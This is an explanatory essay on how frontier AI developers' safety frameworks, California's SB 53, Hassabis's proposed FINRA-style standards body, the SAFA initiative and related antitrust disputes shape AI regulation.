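Which companies count as established depends on the market. Google and Microsoft are the clearest incumbents. Chatbots threatened Google's search business, and it released its own only in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become popular. Microsoft entered largely by investing in OpenAI from 2019 onward. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, were entrants with no older business to protect. By 2026 they and Google led the field, and anyone who starts training advanced models now has to compete with them.

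OpenAI and Anthropic never resisted AI. They resemble Mattel more than DuPont, because they are leading firms shaping the rules for a product they have always sold. The theory that large firms favor fixed compliance costs applies to them, but the prediction about firms that first resist a technology and later support it does not.

### How a company framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how dangerous a model would have to be before it needed extra protection. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. The details differ, but most frameworks have the same steps:

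1. The developer lists severe harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes control.
2. For each harm, it defines a level of capability at which the danger would rise sharply.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached that level.
4. If one has, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further.

One of Anthropic's levels, for example, concerns whether a model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for that level, including filters that block conversations about such weapons and stronger defenses against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level, though it had not established that it had.

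That decision was cautious, but it was entirely Anthropic's own. The company had defined the level, run or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and chosen the safeguards.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Both companies have a point, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. But loosening a standard because a rival is careless weakens it when the public needs it most.

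### Assigning one's own level

Like AI developers, carmakers assign levels to their own products, because the driving automation standard J3016 bases a system's level on what its manufacturer designed it to do. In both industries, the main temptation is to choose a level that is too low.

J3016's levels depend on the carmaker's intention, while an AI developer's levels depend on what its model can do. The developer often doesn't know this until somebody tests the model, because abilities emerge in training that nobody specifically designed. An outsider with enough access could check those abilities, which makes the case for independent testing stronger in AI than it was for SAE's levels. However, when testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the reason may only be that they didn't ask in the right way.

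Carmakers classify their own products, but they all use levels defined by an SAE committee, so Level 2 means the same thing whoever makes the car. Each AI developer defines and names its own levels and also decides which one applies to its products, so a buyer or regulator cannot easily compare levels across companies.

### How California built on the frameworks

California's first attempt to regulate advanced models, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

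A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. It mainly requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law leaves each company to set its own danger levels, and the framework must explain how the company sets them, tests for them, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft.

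Leading developers were already publishing such documents, so the requirement added little to what they already did. Theory predicts this when firms help to shape a law, and SB 53 is clearly looser on verification than the bill it replaced. But it is stricter than having no law. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

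SB 53's penalties give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but it is much harder to catch if it promises only "appropriate evaluation". The law therefore makes specific promises more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk only partly limits this problem, since a vague promise need not be misleading.

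Companies' frameworks must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading developers agreed on a common standard, it could gain some legal weight in California without a vote in the legislature.

### Computing power and revenue as thresholds

SB 53 covers a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. The full duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have to publish a shorter report on each model and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", although the developer can contest this.

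Three invented companies show how the rules sort developers:

| Developer | Operations used | Revenue | California's duties for this model | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | Full | Yes |
| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Reduced | Yes |
| C | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | None | Yes |

Company C is no longer far-fetched. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high, so outsiders may misjudge which models the law covers. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but called computing power "perhaps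 the most important resource" for AI research.

A model below California's line falls outside SB 53's reporting requirements for new models, however capable it is. But a developer with high enough revenue still needs a framework if it has trained even one model above the line. California also counts the computing power used for an earlier model if the developer builds on it, so a model that started from one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and received another 2 × 10²⁵ would cross the line. Anthropic may have counted differently, so its statement does not settle which Claude models California covers.

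The gap will grow if algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by three quarters each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold that a legislature set to cover that capability would no longer cover it within two years, even if no company tried to evade the law.

A fixed computing threshold can also favor the leaders. If two developers build equally capable models, one with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other with 2 × 10²⁶, California regulates only the second model. Established companies are likely to have the best algorithms. The $500 million revenue test instead helps small companies by sparing them most of the cost.

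California may move its line, since SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting in 2027.

### A proposal modeled on Wall Street

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the computing threshold with tests. A new US standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had released it for anyone to download. Models below the thresholds, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

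He modeled the AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Industry would likewise provide most of the AI body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

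The proposal would be much stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further and create a federal agency, like the one that regulates aircraft, with the power to block releases from its first day.

Hassabis' rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the administration had gone well and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent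 had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

### How the public half fell away

The government was already testing some models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reached new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, and on August 4 they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

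The administration decided not to publish its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described discontent among smaller laboratories. They had reason to complain, because a developer that cannot see which models the framework covers cannot tell whether its next one will need a review. Secrecy may make sense for the tests, because publishing them would help people cheat, but it is harder to justify for the framework's scope.

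The FINRA-style body needed more than this framework, and the established firms disagreed about it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new regulation. Both men had commercial reasons, since Meta has released models for anyone to download and Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer.

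Accounts differ on what stopped the plan. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the delay to objections from Zuckerberg and Huang, and adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site, and they are compatible, because the objections may be why the order lacked support.

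Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for developers to coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

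The companies that wanted a public regulator therefore lost to other large companies that did not. This weakens the idea that the whole plan was an attempt to escape outside control. But the private version gives the three companies more power over the standards than Hassabis's original plan would have.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to 李, it would support third-party testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had enough resources.

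The group had discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. It had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

Certified auditors could improve on the present frameworks, under which a developer judges its own model. Their value would depend largely on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could publish a bad result. A common rule for reporting incidents would also make companies easier to compare. Neither measure obviously burdens competitors, and both address weaknesses that critics of self-regulation have pointed out.

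SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September, and this is where the comparison with FINRA is weakest. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. SAFA would have none of these features unless Congress or the administration acted. It would look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, although SAFA's founders planned for outside auditors from the start, while Responsible Care began requiring third-party checks only later.

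| Scheme | Who decides which models count | Who assesses the models | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Bad publicity |
| SB 53 | The legislature, by computing power and revenue | The developer | Fines |
| White House framework | Not public | The government | Voluntary |
| Hassabis's proposal | The standards body, by benchmarks | The body and federal agencies | Eventually, no access to the US market |
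| SAFA, as reported in September | SAFA, by benchmarks | Outside auditors, perhaps also SAFA | Not yet defined |

The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the standards later if their models passed the benchmarks. Membership rules were also unsettled.

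A developer that stays outside SAFA and is not assessed pays nothing. But it may have no say in the rules until its model is good enough to fall under them, and by then the members will have written the tests around their own products. The members sell access to models that run on computers they control, so they can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw a model. An open-weight developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded its model, so it could not meet a standard that required monitoring after release, which SAFA's founders could meet easily.

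That would not make the requirement unreasonable. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, being unable to recall the model is a serious problem. A fairer rule would set a limit on the danger and let each developer show how it stays within that limit, rather than require the methods that the founders already use.

### The case for the developers and against them

Developers' first argument is urgency. Hassabis thinks AI that matches all human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away, and that the technology is advancing faster than scientists' understanding of it. A committee can revise a test every three months, as he proposes, while Congress may take years to pass one law. The case for urgency depends on his forecast, but the other histories support the point about Congress, which took three years to give internet telephone companies access to the 911 network.

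They also argue that they have the expertise, because the people who know how to test advanced models mostly work for the companies that make them. Testing also takes a lot of computing power, which is why Hassabis wants industry to pay for it. City Journal, a conservative magazine, published an argument that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible rules, since nobody has found a political answer to public anxiety about AI.

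Critics reply that expertise does not settle who should decide. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 rule on backup power for phones, argues that developers' decisions must serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that give civil society and the people affected by AI a voice. The Brookings Institution, a research organization, published both articles. The critics' objection would apply even if SAFA's standards were strict, because a private body can set a demanding test for biological weapons and still ignore a harm that its members would rather not discuss.

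Competitors are more worried about entry barriers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that guardrails are needed but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

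The size of the barrier would depend on the threshold and the cost. Suppose a review costs $10 million and a developer releases four models a year. The annual cost of $40 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 40% for one with $100 million. Under Hassabis's plan, the smaller company would pay nothing until one of its models reached the frontier, and would then owe the full amount. Most start-ups would therefore be little affected, but the few good enough to challenge the leaders would face a heavy cost. A fee that rose with revenue would remove much of this problem. The founders' willingness to accept such a fee would be a useful test of their motives, as Florida's rule on disconnect switches was for utilities.

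A costly review would do little to hinder Meta or another company of similar size, which could easily pay for it. If the scheme were voluntary, Meta could also ignore the review, and so could a Chinese developer. Hassabis's version would have reached Chinese developers by controlling access to the US market.

### The antitrust dispute

If competitors ran a standards body, they would be agreeing on rules among themselves instead of asking a government for them, which would raise the antitrust question that Allied Tube faced in 1988.

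In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the problem and called for a coordinated slowdown. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains large models, publicly supported the slowdown that day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so customers get less for their money. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself. Nor do they object to the companies asking Congress or the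 White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs make the same distinction that the Supreme Court made in the conduit case.

The reported evidence of an agreement is mostly public. It includes the essay, the replies, and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone. Executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. The court may be more interested in the private talks about a standards body, although planning to certify auditors is different from agreeing to slow down.

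The companies' request for protection went beyond an essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption in Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to both Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the request "a ruse".

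Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders did, Meta, Cohere and Chinese developers would have time to catch up. If everyone at the frontier did, the slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order and save the leaders a great deal of money.

Supporters of some legal protection argue that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, suggests a safe harbor like the one that already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, replies in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination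 Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One recalled a long history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the hazard.

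That reasoning would threaten an agreed slowdown much more than it would threaten a common form for reporting incidents, because only the slowdown limits how hard companies compete. Most of SAFA's reported functions don't limit competition either, but Hassabis's July proposal included both kinds of measure.

Guidance would also protect the companies less than an exemption. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan, but the letter does not stop customers from suing. If a standards organization notifies the government, another federal law reduces the damages it may have to pay. The law defines such an organization as one that is open, balances interests and allows appeals, so a body that three companies controlled might not qualify. If the founders wanted that protection, they would have to give some of their critics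 a say in the standards.
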